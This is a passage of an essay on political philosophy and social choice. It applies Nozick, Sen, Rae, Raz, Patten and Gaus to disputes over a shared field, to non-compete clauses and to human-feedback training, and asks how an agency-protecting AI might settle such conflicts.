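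Kronman proposed allowing a kind of advantage if the people it works against end up better off in the long run than they would under a ban. Suppose the builder's geologist has found a valuable mineral under the field, and the builder buys the land without mentioning it. If buyers always had to disclose such finds, fewer would pay for surveys, and landowners in general might end up poorer. Letting buyers force sales at gunpoint would have no such benefit for landowners. The test's weakness is that it measures effects on a group over a long period, and the neighbour who sold too cheaply may never own another field on which to make up the loss.

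### Non-compete clauses

These disagreements have practical consequences for non-compete clauses. Michigan Public's *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes* (2025) describes these as employment terms that prevent workers from joining a competitor or starting a rival business, usually for a certain time and within a certain area. If a hairdresser's contract bars her from working at any other salon in town for a year after she leaves, she may stay in a job she dislikes, and her employer can more safely refuse her a pay rise. This is the kind of pressure Hale described, because it works only if a court or an AI will enforce the clause.

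Under Nozick's test, whether the salon's noncompete clause was an offer or a threat depends on when the worker first saw it. If it was in the job advertisement, it was an offer, because refusing would have left her where she was. If the salon produced it on her first morning, after she had given up her old job, it was a threat, because in the normal course of events she would have started work without it. Late notice is common. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2021) found in *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force* that about a third of workers with such clauses first saw them after accepting the job, and only a tenth negotiated over them.

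To apply Kronman's test, the AI would need to know whether workers in general gain from the clauses. Employers may train workers more, or trust them with more secrets, if those workers can't take what they learn to a rival. But National Law Review's *Noncompete Agreements* (2026) cites studies finding that the clauses reduce wages and make it harder to start new businesses. The article is openly hostile to the clauses, so its summary may leave out evidence in their favour. The answer may well be different for a hairdresser than for an engineer who knows a company's designs.

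In April 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, voted three to two for a rule banning nearly all non-competes nationwide. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Strategy On Noncompetes* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that the rule would affect about 18% of American workers. A tax services firm sued, and a federal court in Texas blocked the rule in August 2024, before it took effect. The court held that the FTC lacked the authority to make the rule, but did not decide whether non-competes are compatible with workers' freedom.

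Both sides of the dispute over the FTC's worker noncompete rule appealed to freedom. Bloomberg Government's *Trump FTC Moves to Stop Defending Worker Noncompete Rule* quotes Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it made the rule, as saying that people who lose economic liberty also lose "all sorts of other freedoms". Her successor, Ferguson (2025), objected in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the rule would have extinguished thirty million existing private contracts. Khan was defending workers' present freedom to leave, while Ferguson was defending the agreements they had already made.

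The FTC dropped its appeals in September 2025. In February 2026 it formally deleted the rule, as recorded in its *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026). It now challenges individual clauses, but National Law Review's *Noncompete Agreements in 2026* (2026) found that this had led to little beyond one case against a pet cremation company and some warning letters. State laws vary widely. Washington has enacted a complete ban, while Florida made the clauses easier to enforce against high earners in 2025. Congress has several bills before it. According to EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026), the latest was introduced in October 2026 and would ban non-competes for workers who earn less than a set amount, reportedly $100,000 a year.

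An AI can follow local law on enforcement and still do a lot to help the hairdresser. Starr and his colleagues found that non-competes are common even in states where courts won't enforce them, so some workers probably stay in their jobs because of a clause with no legal force. If the AI told them the clause was unenforceable, it would restore their options without breaking a valid agreement. Where the clause is valid, the AI could suggest a narrower promise, such as not taking the client list, or ask the salon to pay her while she waits for the clause to expire.

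### Wilt Chamberlain and the village singer

Even agreements that nobody regrets can interfere with an AI's efforts to keep people's power roughly equal. Nozick asks readers to start with whatever distribution of wealth they consider just. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket. A million people come to watch, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Everybody who paid did so willingly, and people who stayed at home still have their original shares. Nozick finds it hard to see how a just distribution could become unjust in this way.

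He also imagined a socialist society where somebody melts down personal possessions to build a machine, and gives people philosophy lectures in exchange for operating it. To keep the means of production in common ownership, the society would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults". Gifts also disturb the pattern, as when a parent helps a child. Nozick concluded that any distribution with an egalitarian element will break down unless somebody keeps stopping transfers or taking back what people have received.

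This applies to Heitzig and Potham's formula. Suppose each of the two hundred villagers has 5 bits of power, and one of them is a gifted singer. The other 199 each buy a ticket to the singer's concert, which lowers each buyer's power by 0.01 bits. With ξ = 1, the total penalty rises from 6.25 to at least 6.26, however powerful the singer becomes. Hearing the concert doesn't offset the buyers' loss of power, because they were already able to hear it before they paid. So the AI would want everyone to be able to buy a ticket but would prefer that no one did.

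An AI that planned further ahead would predict that the singer will stop performing if nobody pays, so it might allow the concert and redistribute some of the money later. Heitzig and Potham also describe a version in which the AI helps its user freely as long as aggregate power doesn't fall in the long run. This version would allow more private agreements, but it could still block the concert if the audience's losses outweighed the concert's later benefits.

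This need not be as intrusive as Nozick's phrase "continuous interference" suggests. If the AI announced a yearly tax in advance, the singer could plan around it and nobody would have to supervise ticket sales. Nozick would still object, since he thought taxing earnings was like forcing people to work. But people who don't share his view of property have little reason to accept that comparison, and a predictable tax leaves the singer free to decide whether to perform.

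G. A. Cohen replied to Nozick in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1977) that the exchange does affect people who weren't part of it, because what someone can do with their share depends on how much everybody else has. Suppose the singer uses the ticket money to buy all the rented houses in the village. A family that never went to a concert now needs the singer's permission to stay in its home, and children born later will grow up with the same landlord. The audience agreed to pay for some songs, but may never have considered that their money could give the singer this power over their neighbours.

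Nozick anticipated part of this in a footnote. He granted that a transfer might change other people's options, but asked what would follow if the two parties had independently used their holdings with the same result. In the village they probably couldn't have. If 199 people spend their money separately on sweets, none of them can buy the houses.

Cohen's reply justifies limiting what the singer can do to other people with the money, but it gives the AI much less reason to object to the singer buying a grand piano. An AI could therefore allow the concert but restrict the singer from buying the houses, or give tenants secure leases no matter who owns the houses. Heitzig and Potham's formula can't make this distinction directly, as the earlier case of the landlord and the tenant showed.

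## Which decisions may a group make for its members?

An agreement usually binds only the people who made it, but some decisions bind everyone in a group. If two hundred villagers own a field together, they all have to live with the decision to build a house on it or leave it open. The same is true of which side of the road they drive on and whether they build a flood wall. When people disagree about such decisions, no procedure can give all of them what they want.

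Members can make other decisions separately, even if they look collective. The villagers could vote on one colour for all their front doors, but each household could also choose its own. So an AI that protects agency needs to know how a group should settle matters that its members can't settle separately, and which matters the group shouldn't vote on.

### Why majority rule?

In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which voting rule people would choose if they didn't know what proposals would come up and wanted to get their own way as often as possible. His answer was simple majority rule, and Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that no other rule does as well under Rae's assumptions. Rae assumed that every vote is between a proposal and leaving things as they are, that each voter is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, whatever the others think,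 and that people mind getting a change they don't want exactly as much as missing one they do want.

With three voters, there are eight equally likely combinations of views. The table shows how many voters get the result they prefer under majority rule and under a rule that requires unanimity for any change.

| Voters in favour | Number of combinations | Satisfied under majority rule | Satisfied if change needs unanimity |
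|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Over the eight combinations, voters get their way 18 times out of 24 (75%) under majority rule and 15 times (62.5%) under unanimity. The whole difference comes from the cases where one voter blocks a change that the other two want. In larger groups too, no other rule can satisfy more people in any single vote than majority rule, because the option with more supporters always wins. But the benefit to each person shrinks as the group grows. With two hundred villagers, each gets the result they prefer about 53% of the time, only slightly more often than if a coin toss decided.

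The result also depends on treating the two kinds of disappointment as equally bad. Under majority rule, each of three voters gets an unwanted change in one vote out of eight and misses a wanted change equally often. Under unanimity, no voter gets an unwanted change, but each misses a wanted one in three votes out of eight. Unanimity is therefore better for all three if getting an unwanted change is more than twice as bad as missing a wanted one. This could easily be true of irreversible changes, such as pouring concrete over an old meadow, which gives an AI a reason to ask for more than a bare majority before it helps with them.

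### Permanent losers and unequal stakes

Suppose 120 villagers belong to one church and 80 to another, and each church votes as a bloc on everything, so the 120 always win. Majority rule still satisfies more people than any other rule, an average of 60% compared with 50% for a coin toss, but the 80 would be better off with the coin toss. Rae's argument was persuasive because everyone could expect to win equally often, which isn't true in this village.

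Heitzig and Potham's AI might not detect the problem, because it doesn't form beliefs about anyone's actual goals. If it treated every villager as equally likely to want either result, it would predict that the eighty win about half their votes.

Majority rule can also work badly when everyone loses equally often. Three people might vote each month on a proposal that gives two of them £1 each and costs the third £10, with a different loser each time. The two who gain always outvote the third, so over three months each person ends up £8 worse off. If they instead followed one ballot drawn at random, the loser's ballot would block the proposal a third of the time, and each person's expected loss would fall to about £5.33.

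Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, study this kind of problem in general, allowing people to care more about some votes than others. They find that majority rule is the best available rule in many situations, but when people's preferences are correlated, another rule can be better for every voter. In the example, letting the person with £10 at stake decide would be better still, provided the others could tell who that was.

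Rae and Taylor considered only votes between two options. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, gives an example with three, in which 30%, 45% and 25% of voters hold different rankings. In the village it could look like this:

| Villagers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | House | Orchard | Meadow |
| 90 | Orchard | Meadow | House |
| 50 | Meadow | House | Orchard |

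If everybody votes once for their favourite, the orchard wins with 90 votes. If the meadow is dropped for coming last and the villagers hold a run-off, the house beats the orchard by 110 to 90. If they first choose between the house and the orchard, and then between the winner and the meadow, the meadow wins by 140 to 60. All three procedures are common, so an AI that knew the villagers' preferences could get any of the three results by choosing the procedure. The villagers should settle on one before anybody knows how people will vote.

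### Does a losing voter govern herself?

Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that even a perfectly fair vote doesn't let the losers govern themselves. He thought autonomous people take responsibility for deciding what they ought to do, so they can't treat a command as binding merely because of who gave it. A villager who voted against the house and has to put up with it is living by other people's decision, even though they had a vote. Wolff accepted that authority and autonomy are compatible in a direct democracy where every law passes unanimously, but he didn't think this could last in practice.

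He seems to be right about the losers. But requiring unanimity wouldn't help much with the field, because if 199 villagers want the house and one refuses, the 199 must live with that one person's decision. Whenever people disagree about a shared outcome, somebody ends up with a result they voted against. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen defended majority rule on the more modest ground that it leaves as few people as possible living under rules they oppose, which is close to what Rae measured. People who lose a vote have still had an equal share in making the decision, which is worth something, though less than deciding for themselves.

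Wolff also thought people could have good reasons to go along with a law that has no authority over them, for example to avoid chaos. An AI could take a similar attitude toward the villagers who lost the vote. It can stop them from blocking the digger without pretending that they chose the house, and it can help them campaign to win the next vote.

### Pink walls and prejudiced majorities

People who are outvoted aren't ruling themselves, so there is a strong case for leaving people's own affairs out of the vote. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the common objection that majority decisions can be illiberal. If you want pink walls in your house, society should let you have them even if most of your neighbours would prefer white.

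One way to protect people's private choices is to discount preferences that interfere with them. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, argues that a liberal measure of social welfare should leave out the satisfaction of racist or malicious preferences. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a majority so prejudiced that they dislike even knowing that a minority is around. If a utilitarian counts this dislike, removing the minority could be the best policy. R. M. Hare replied that real prejudice is never intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering, but Chang points out that a large enough majority can make up for any lack of intensity.

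To discount these preferences in an election, an AI would have to find out why people voted as they did. Keeping certain subjects off the ballot is simpler, because nobody has to inspect the voters' motives. But somebody has to decide which subjects are private, and Sen found a further difficulty that remains even if everyone agrees about that.

### Two readers and one book

Sen proved that protecting private choices can conflict with the Pareto principle, under which an outcome that everyone prefers to another should rank higher. His theorem is about rules that use people's preferences to rank possible outcomes. No such rule can always identify a best outcome if it has to meet three conditions:

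- It has to work whatever people happen to prefer.
- It has to follow the Pareto principle.
- At least two people must each have one private choice in which their own preference settles the ranking.

Sen's example is a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which only one person can read. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than let Lewd be exposed to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it. Failing that, he would like to read it himself, and he thinks leaving it unread would be a waste. The proof takes four steps:

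1. "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Lewd reads, so his preference settles the matter. He would rather read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
2. "Prude reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Prude reads. He would rather not, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. By the Pareto principle, "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it".
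4. So "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it", which ranks above "nobody reads it", which ranks above "Prude reads it". Whichever outcome society picks, another one ranks above it.

The proof also works when the two private choices have no outcome in common. Suppose Ann decides between outcomes A and B, and Ben between C and D. If Ann's order of preference is D, A, B, C and Ben's is B, C, D, A, then Ann's choice puts A above B and Ben's puts C above D. Both of them prefer B to C and D to A, so the ranking is circular again: A is above B, B above C, C above D, and D above A.

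An AI that controlled the book would have to choose between letting both men do as they liked and satisfying a preference they share. If it let them do as they liked, Lewd would read the book, although both would rather Prude did. If it gave the book to Prude to satisfy that preference, it would go against his wish not to read it.

Adopting the republican view of freedom wouldn't avoid the conflict. On this view, people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* that this view is formally very similar to Sen's condition and runs into a version of the same problem.

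### Could Prude give up his right?

Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that a person's right should lapse when using it would leave that person worse off. Prude has a right to leave the book unread. But if he uses it, Lewd will use his own right and read the book, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better to waive his right. This removes the second step of the proof, and Prude reads the book.

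Gibbard's own example was about marriage. Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for the judge, who is happy to do whatever she wants. Edwin would rather stay single, but he would sooner marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. The preferences follow the same pattern as with the book, so Edwin waives his right to stay single. This is fine if Edwin thinks it over and proposes, but it would be alarming if an AI inferred the waiver from his preferences and arranged the wedding.

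A waiver that people actually make is much easier to defend. Chang argues that liberal rights are alienable, so they protect people only when they choose to invoke them. Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude*, also sees nothing illiberal in the two men agreeing that Prude will read the book, even if the deal is silly.

But each man would be tempted to cheat, Prude by not reading and Lewd by borrowing the book. A commenter on Holbo's post points out that if the state enforces the deal as a contract, Lewd could eventually go to prison for reading a novel. A court would also struggle to tell whether Prude was reading or just turning the pages. A capable AI might be able to tell, but only by watching him closely, and that loss of privacy would harm Prude more than the broken promise would harm Lewd.

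The economist Pedro Schwartz, writing for Econlib, would make one of the two men the book's owner. If Lewd owns it, Prude can buy it from him at a high price and lock it away unread. This ends the cycle, and it's how people deal with most things that exist in one copy. But it drops the assumption that both men have a right to read the book, since whoever doesn't own it needs the owner's permission. As in the bargain over the field, it matters a great deal who owns it first.

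In *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, Saari and Petron propose limiting private choices that other people strongly oppose. They count an objection as strong if the objector ranks at least one other option between the two at issue. For example, Prude strongly objects to Lewd reading the book rather than leaving it unread, because Prude ranks reading it himself between those two options. Saari and Petron prove that in every cycle of Sen's kind, each person strongly objects to someone else's choice, so forbidding choices that provoke strong objections removes the cycles.

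They compare this to noise laws, which the authorities enforce only when someone complains. That is sensible for noise but would be terrible for religion, because a bigot could block a neighbour's worship by ranking it low enough. The test also depends on which options are listed. Someone could turn a weak objection into a strong one by adding an option that ranks between the two being compared, much as the architect won the field by drawing more houses.

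### Rights as permitted actions

Robert Nozick rejected the first two steps of Sen's proof. He argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a right to read doesn't let anyone's preferences determine how society ranks outcomes. When people exercise their rights, they fix certain facts about the world, and society can choose only among the possibilities that remain. Once Lewd decides to read his own copy of a book, society has no outcomes left to rank.

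Robert Sugden took a similar view, and economists later formalised it using game forms. A game form lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination, but not anyone's preferences. Sugden (1993), in *Rights*, calls this a procedural way of describing rights, in contrast to Sen's.

*Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) retells an example from 1992 that supports the procedural view. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first would most like both of them to wear white. The second would most like to wear blue while the first wears white. Neither knows what the other wants, so each avoids the colour that could lead to their own worst outcome, and both wear white.

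The second person would rather have worn blue next to the other's white, which differs from the actual outcome only in the colour of his own shirt. By Sen's definition, society has therefore failed to respect his right to choose that colour. But he picked the shirt himself and nobody stopped him, so it's hard to see how anyone violated his rights.

Pattanaik and Xu also observe that when there is only one copy of the book, Prude and Lewd aren't making two separate decisions, because somebody has to allocate the book. That makes Sen's story a rather poor example of private choice, but a second copy doesn't remove the conflict. Lewd would read his copy and Prude would leave the other one alone, though both would prefer that Prude read the book and Lewd didn't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara note in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*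 (2003) that economists have proved several versions of Sen's result for game forms.

Game forms also leave open which actions people should be allowed to take. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a smoker and a non-smoker in a public place. One game form lets the smoker smoke, and another lets the non-smoker refuse. Both are clear, so the villagers would need some other reason to prefer one. Sen made much the same reply in 1992. Pattanaik and Xu point out that some rights also depend on motives. An employer may be free to dismiss a worker but not to dismiss him for being a Muslim, and a list of permitted actions doesn't distinguish the two.

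Even so, Nozick and Sugden seem to have the better account of what a right is, and an AI could follow it. It would let Lewd read his book without having to judge that this is the best outcome. It would also have to accept that people who make their own choices sometimes reach a result they all like less than another. It could point this out and help them agree on something else, but it shouldn't arrange the other result for them. An AI that maximised aggregate power would need a side constraint, because nothing in the formula marks a choice as belonging to one person.

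### Should people vote on what an AI says?

Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. People compare several answers to the same question, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Mishra treats these raters as voters and asks whether any democratic rule could combine their preferences.

Mishra first applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options. If a rule works for any set of rankings, always produces a consistent ranking, follows the Pareto principle, and ranks any two options without regard to what people think of a third, it copies one person's strict preferences. Mishra then applies Sen's theorem and concludes that human feedback can't align a model with everybody's values. The paper recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for particular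 groups of users.

Mishra's example of Sen's theorem doesn't work. A model can answer that political party X is fascist, that it isn't, or that the matter is complicated. One rater ranks "complicated" first, "fascist" second and "not fascist" third. The other ranks "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" third. According to Mishra, respecting the raters' private preferences puts "not fascist" above "complicated" and "complicated" above "fascist", and this conflicts with the Pareto principle. But the only preference both raters share is for "complicated" over "fascist", and this order respects it.

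But both raters agree only that "complicated" is better than "fascist", which fits that ranking, so the model can answer "not fascist" without breaking any of Sen's conditions. A cycle would arise only if the second rater ranked "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" last. Sen's theorem is still true, but this pair of raters doesn't show that it causes trouble for AI training.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem concerns choices that are private to one person. If a model gives everyone the same answer about party X, that answer isn't private to any one rater, just as the use of the field isn't private to any one villager. An answer that only one user will read is more like the colour of that user's walls. Developers could let each user decide how bluntly a model talks to them about politics, without a vote. But some answers, such as instructions for making a weapon,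 affect other people even if only one user reads them, so they shouldn't be up to each user.

Building models for particular groups wouldn't rule out the conflict either, since Sen's theorem applies even to two people. Mishra concludes that feedback training will leave a model misaligned with every user in some respect, which goes further than the theorem. Sen showed that no rule can handle every possible set of preferences. How often real users' preferences clash in this way is an empirical question.

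### What if somebody's own situation changes?

Mariotti and Veneziani (2017) prove another impossibility using the principle, inspired by Mill, that society shouldn't penalise a person for a change in their situation that doesn't affect others. They show that any social decision rule that respects unanimity and satisfies a general version of this principle must be dictatorial, meaning that one person always decides.

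Heitzig and Potham's formula, for example, weighs people's interests and breaks the principle. Suppose the AI can support one of two plans for the field, and ξ is 1.

| | Plan 1: builder, neighbour | Total penalty | Plan 2: builder, neighbour | Total penalty | AI supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 bits, 2 bits | 0.5 | 1 bit, 4 bits | 0.5625 | Plan 1 |
| After the builder learns carpentry | 4 bits, 2 bits | 0.3125 | 3 bits, 4 bits | 0.1875 | Plan 2 |

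The builder spends a winter in their own workshop learning carpentry, which gives them 2 more bits under either plan and makes no difference to the neighbour. Because of this, the AI switches from Plan 1 to the plan that is worse for the builder, who gets one bit less than Plan 1 would have provided.

Many people wouldn't mind this. Anyone who supports progressive taxation thinks that society may do more for the neighbour once the builder needs less help, and can reject the general principle. The theorem is more of a problem for people who want an AI to weigh everyone's interests in every decision and also to leave them alone in their own workshops. They could get closer to what they want by having the AI weigh interests only where people have to share a result.

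### Leaving instead of voting

The eighty villagers who always lose could found a village of their own. Both churches could then run their affairs as they liked, which no voting rule could achieve while they lived together. Moving also gives each person much more control than voting does. Someone who moves to another village will certainly live under different rules, but one vote among two hundred changes the result only about 6% of the time under Rae's assumptions.

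In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick proposed a framework in which people can found any kind of community they like and leave any they don't. A community may forbid its members to own property or read certain books, but the framework may not impose such rules on everyone. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas similarly compares a free society to a group of islands. Its associations needn't be liberal or democratic internally, because their authority rests on their members' willingness to stay.

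People who leave a group can lose a great deal. A Hutterite colony in Manitoba expelled some men after they joined another church. The colony held all property in common, and in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) the Supreme Court of Canada decided that the men had no right to a share of it. Kukathas doesn't think that large losses make people unfree to leave. That may be true of negative freedom, but someone who would lose their home, savings and family by leaving has much less effective capacity to do so. An AI could find them a house and a job and teach them to manage money, but it couldn't replace their family.

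Children didn't choose their community and can't leave it on their own. Nozick admitted they present harder problems and thought that somebody must make sure they learn about the alternatives. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, when they are about 14. Justice Douglas objected that the Court should have asked what the children wanted. Kukathas accepted that his view would mean tolerating communities that left children illiterate or denied them conventional medical care.

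An AI that protects agency could hardly accept that, because an adult who can't read and has never spoken to an outsider would find it very hard to leave. It would have to insist on some schooling and contact with outsiders. The Amish might reply that this would gradually destroy their way of life, and for some communities they could be right. The AI would then be putting the children's future choices ahead of the parents' wish to pass on their way of life.

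Separate communities can also harm each other. If the eighty settle upstream and dam the river, the people they left behind will run short of water, and moving again won't restore it. The two villages would need a way to settle the dispute, such as a joint vote, a bargain or a fixed boundary, and each of these has the same problems between villages as within one. They might also disagree about who gets the field, since the eighty owned part of it before they left.

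Somebody also has to guarantee the right to leave. An AI that did this would be as hard to resist as one that enforced boundaries, and people who objected to how it used its power would have no other community to move to.

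## Can any rule or procedure be neutral between ethical views?

People who can't escape an AI's rule by moving away have a strong reason to object if the rule rests on somebody else's idea of how to live. Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether governments can avoid making such rules. Nearly every rule for the field has helped either the builder or the neighbour, but that alone doesn't make the rules biased. Whether a rule is neutral depends on what it is supposed to keep equal. A referee can apply the same rules to two teams even though one of them loses.

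### Softball, cricket and an official church

The political philosopher Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, imagines a council that has never allowed team sports on its field. It now lets any group sign up to play whatever it likes. Many local people want to play softball, but only a handful want to play cricket, too few for a proper game. The new policy makes softball much easier to play but does very little for the cricketers.

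This policy violates neutrality of effect, which forbids a government to make one conception of the good (a person's view of what makes life worth living) more successful than its rivals, compared with some baseline. But almost every policy violates it. As Patten points out, even basic liberties make boring and unpopular ways of life harder to sustain, because people are free to abandon those ways of life. Few liberals think society owes anyone compensation for this.

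Neutrality of justification, which Charles Larmore defended in *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), allows a state to make decisions with unequal results as long as it can justify them without assuming that one conception of the good is better than another. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls preferred a similar standard, neutrality of aim, under which the state shouldn't set out to promote any particular religion or complete moral philosophy. The council meets both standards if it only wanted more people to use the field.

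Patten thinks such tests are too easy to pass. Suppose legislators have no opinion on whether the majority's religion is true, but make it official because this will increase the government's authority. Their reason is neutral, yet an official church is one of the clearest cases of favouritism.

He therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to be equally accommodating to rival conceptions of the good. The state equalises the help or hindrance people get, not their success, like a philanthropist who gives two projects the same money without trying to make them do equally well. The table applies the tests to the council, with one extra policy for comparison.

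| Policy | Equal effects? | Neutral reasons? | Equal treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any group may book the field for any sport | No, softball gains far more | Yes | Yes |
| The council also pays cricketers from elsewhere to come, until both sports get as many games | Roughly | Possibly | No, cricket gets extra help |
| The majority's church becomes official, to strengthen the government | No | Yes | No |

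Equal treatment is the most promising of these for an AI, and the American rule about content-neutral laws is similar. But equal treatment doesn't determine who gets the field. Patten describes three ways for a state to treat people equally. It can set general rules and leave the rest to the market, so the village would sell the field and the builder would probably buy it. It can provide things nearly everybody values, such as a fire station, which would leave both the builder and the neighbour without the field. Or it can give each group a different kind of help, perhaps by keeping the field open and finding the builder another plot. Patten calls the market approach the purest, but says a state sometimes has good reason to use one of the others.

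He derives neutrality from the value of a fair opportunity for self-determination, meaning the chance to pursue whatever conception of the good one holds, and he also does not claim that this foundation is neutral. If a council builds an expensive lacrosse stadium out of general taxes and does nothing comparable for other interests, people who dislike lacrosse have less money for their own aims. That is unfair even if the council treats all visitors to the stadium alike.

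Because Patten starts from this value, he can say that the state owes no neutrality to views hostile to other people's self-determination. He also treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other reasons can outweigh. His theory is coherent, but it is not strictly neutral, because its justification depends on a substantive ethical view.

### Raz's case for taking sides

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a liberal state shouldn't be neutral about the good. Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz combined liberalism with perfectionism, the view that the state has a duty to promote the good of its people. Philosophers had traditionally seen the two as opposed.

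Raz connected them through autonomy. Autonomous people partly shape their own lives, which requires suitable mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive. The man can choose when to eat and whether to scratch his left ear, but little else. A woman on a desert island has larger choices, but a fierce animal constantly hunts her, so she can think only about staying alive. Both make plenty of choices, but neither is autonomous, so counting their options would be misleading.

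Raz also thought autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. A government therefore has no reason to preserve worthless options, but it should keep valuable ones available, for example by subsidising them. He still opposed using force to stop harmless vices, because imprisoning people prevents them from doing much more than the vice.

An AI that followed Raz would have more grounds for settling the dispute over the field. If this is the last open land within walking distance and there are empty plots by the road, building the house would remove a valuable option from the village and banning it wouldn't, so the AI would favour the neighbour. If meadows surround the village and young families are leaving because they can't find homes, it would favour the builder. Planning officers reason in a similar way, and it seems more sensible than comparing bits of power. But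 the AI would have to judge how valuable country walks are, and it would overrule villagers who disagreed.

Patten's main objection is that incentives won't persuade everyone and can be unfair to those they don't persuade, even if the state has judged correctly which activities are worthwhile. If a subsidy draws some fans of musicals to the opera, for instance, tickets for musicals may become more expensive and the shows may get worse. The remaining fans, who don't enjoy opera, then lose out. Patten accepts that a modest subsidy could be justified if it stopped opera from vanishing, but he thinks the unfairness should count against it.

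A more basic objection is that people disagree about whether autonomy is valuable. Suppose a religious community raises a girl to let her elders choose her husband and work. She agrees with them, and considers it a kind of pride to want to decide for herself. Raz would say her life lacks something important, while her elders would say obedience makes it good.

Raz replied that in societies where people often change jobs, homes and partners, nobody can live well without being able to choose. This argument is strong for people in those societies but weaker for a community that has kept its distance from them. Raz believed that communities that don't support autonomy harm their children, and that the majority may encourage such communities to change. But he usually recommended toleration where members could live decent lives, because people suddenly removed from such a community may be unable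 to cope.

The objection also applies to an agency-protecting AI before it has settled any dispute, because its designers have chosen to protect people's capacity to form aims and act on them, rather than piety, honour or the survival of a tradition. The AI could wait for the daughter to ask for help. Even then, knowing that it would help her leave might make her obedience something she has to keep choosing, which may be what her elders wanted to avoid. Supporters of agency would do better to defend this commitment than to deny it.

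### Can a rule be acceptable to people who disagree?

Many liberals reply that a political principle only has to be justifiable to each person who will live under it, and doesn't need foundations that they all share. Rawls argued that reasonable people in a free society will go on disagreeing about religion and morality, because the evidence is complicated, the concepts are vague and their experiences differ. Yet a Catholic, a follower of Kant and a follower of Mill can all support freedom of conscience for their own reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus.

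The reply depends on whose agreement counts. Rawls meant people willing to offer others fair terms of cooperation as free and equal citizens, which leaves out anyone who thinks that women or unbelievers aren't equals. Larmore, who later based neutrality on respect for persons, accepted that this respect can't depend on people's agreement, because it is the reason for seeking their agreement. So public justification also starts from an ethical commitment. The commitment is modest, and people with very different religions can hold it, but some people reject it.

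Under Rawls's version, the villagers could vote to keep the meadow simply because they find it beautiful. He required this kind of justification mainly for constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. He mentioned laws that create national parks and preserve wilderness as examples of matters that usually fall outside these categories.

*Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* contrasts Rawls with Gerald Gaus, who applied neutrality to every level of political decision-making. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gaus held roughly that a rule is justified only if each person has sufficient reason, from their own point of view, to prefer it to having no rule on the matter, though their reasons may differ. *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012) defines neutrality by this kind of justification, so a state is neutral if it uses only coercion that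 it can publicly justify, even if its laws affect people unequally.

We can try this test on the field. Suppose the builder and the neighbour, after thinking it over, rank five possibilities as follows, where "no rule" means that each does whatever they can get away with.

| Rank | Builder | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build anywhere | Keep the whole field open |
| 2 | Build in one corner | Toss a coin |
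| 3 | Toss a coin | Build in one corner |
| 4 | No rule | No rule |
| 5 | Keep the whole field open | Build anywhere |

Each person's favourite fails the test, because the other would prefer no rule. This prevents either of them from imposing a private view of what land is for. But both the corner and the coin toss pass, and the builder and the neighbour disagree about which is better. Gaus expected this to happen often. He thought a society could gradually settle on one of the acceptable rules, and that everybody would then have reason to follow it, but the builder and the neighbour have no such history to rely on.

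The result also depends on what happens when there is no rule. If the builder owns a digger and nobody will stop it, having no rule means that the house goes up. The builder then ranks having no rule second, and every rule fails the test, because the only rule the builder prefers to having none is unacceptable to the neighbour. If the AI would instead stop any digger until the two agreed, the neighbour would rank having no rule second and could reject every rule except one that keeps the field open. So the AI can't use the test to decide what to do when the two don't agree.

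### What each procedure takes for granted

When no rule gives an answer, the AI could follow a procedure without judging who is right. But to use any of the usual procedures, it would still have to answer some of the disputed questions.

| Procedure | Who has standing? | Where does it start? | Which options does it allow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing both sides | Anyone the judge recognises as a party | Usually with somebody's complaint | Whatever the parties or the judge suggest |
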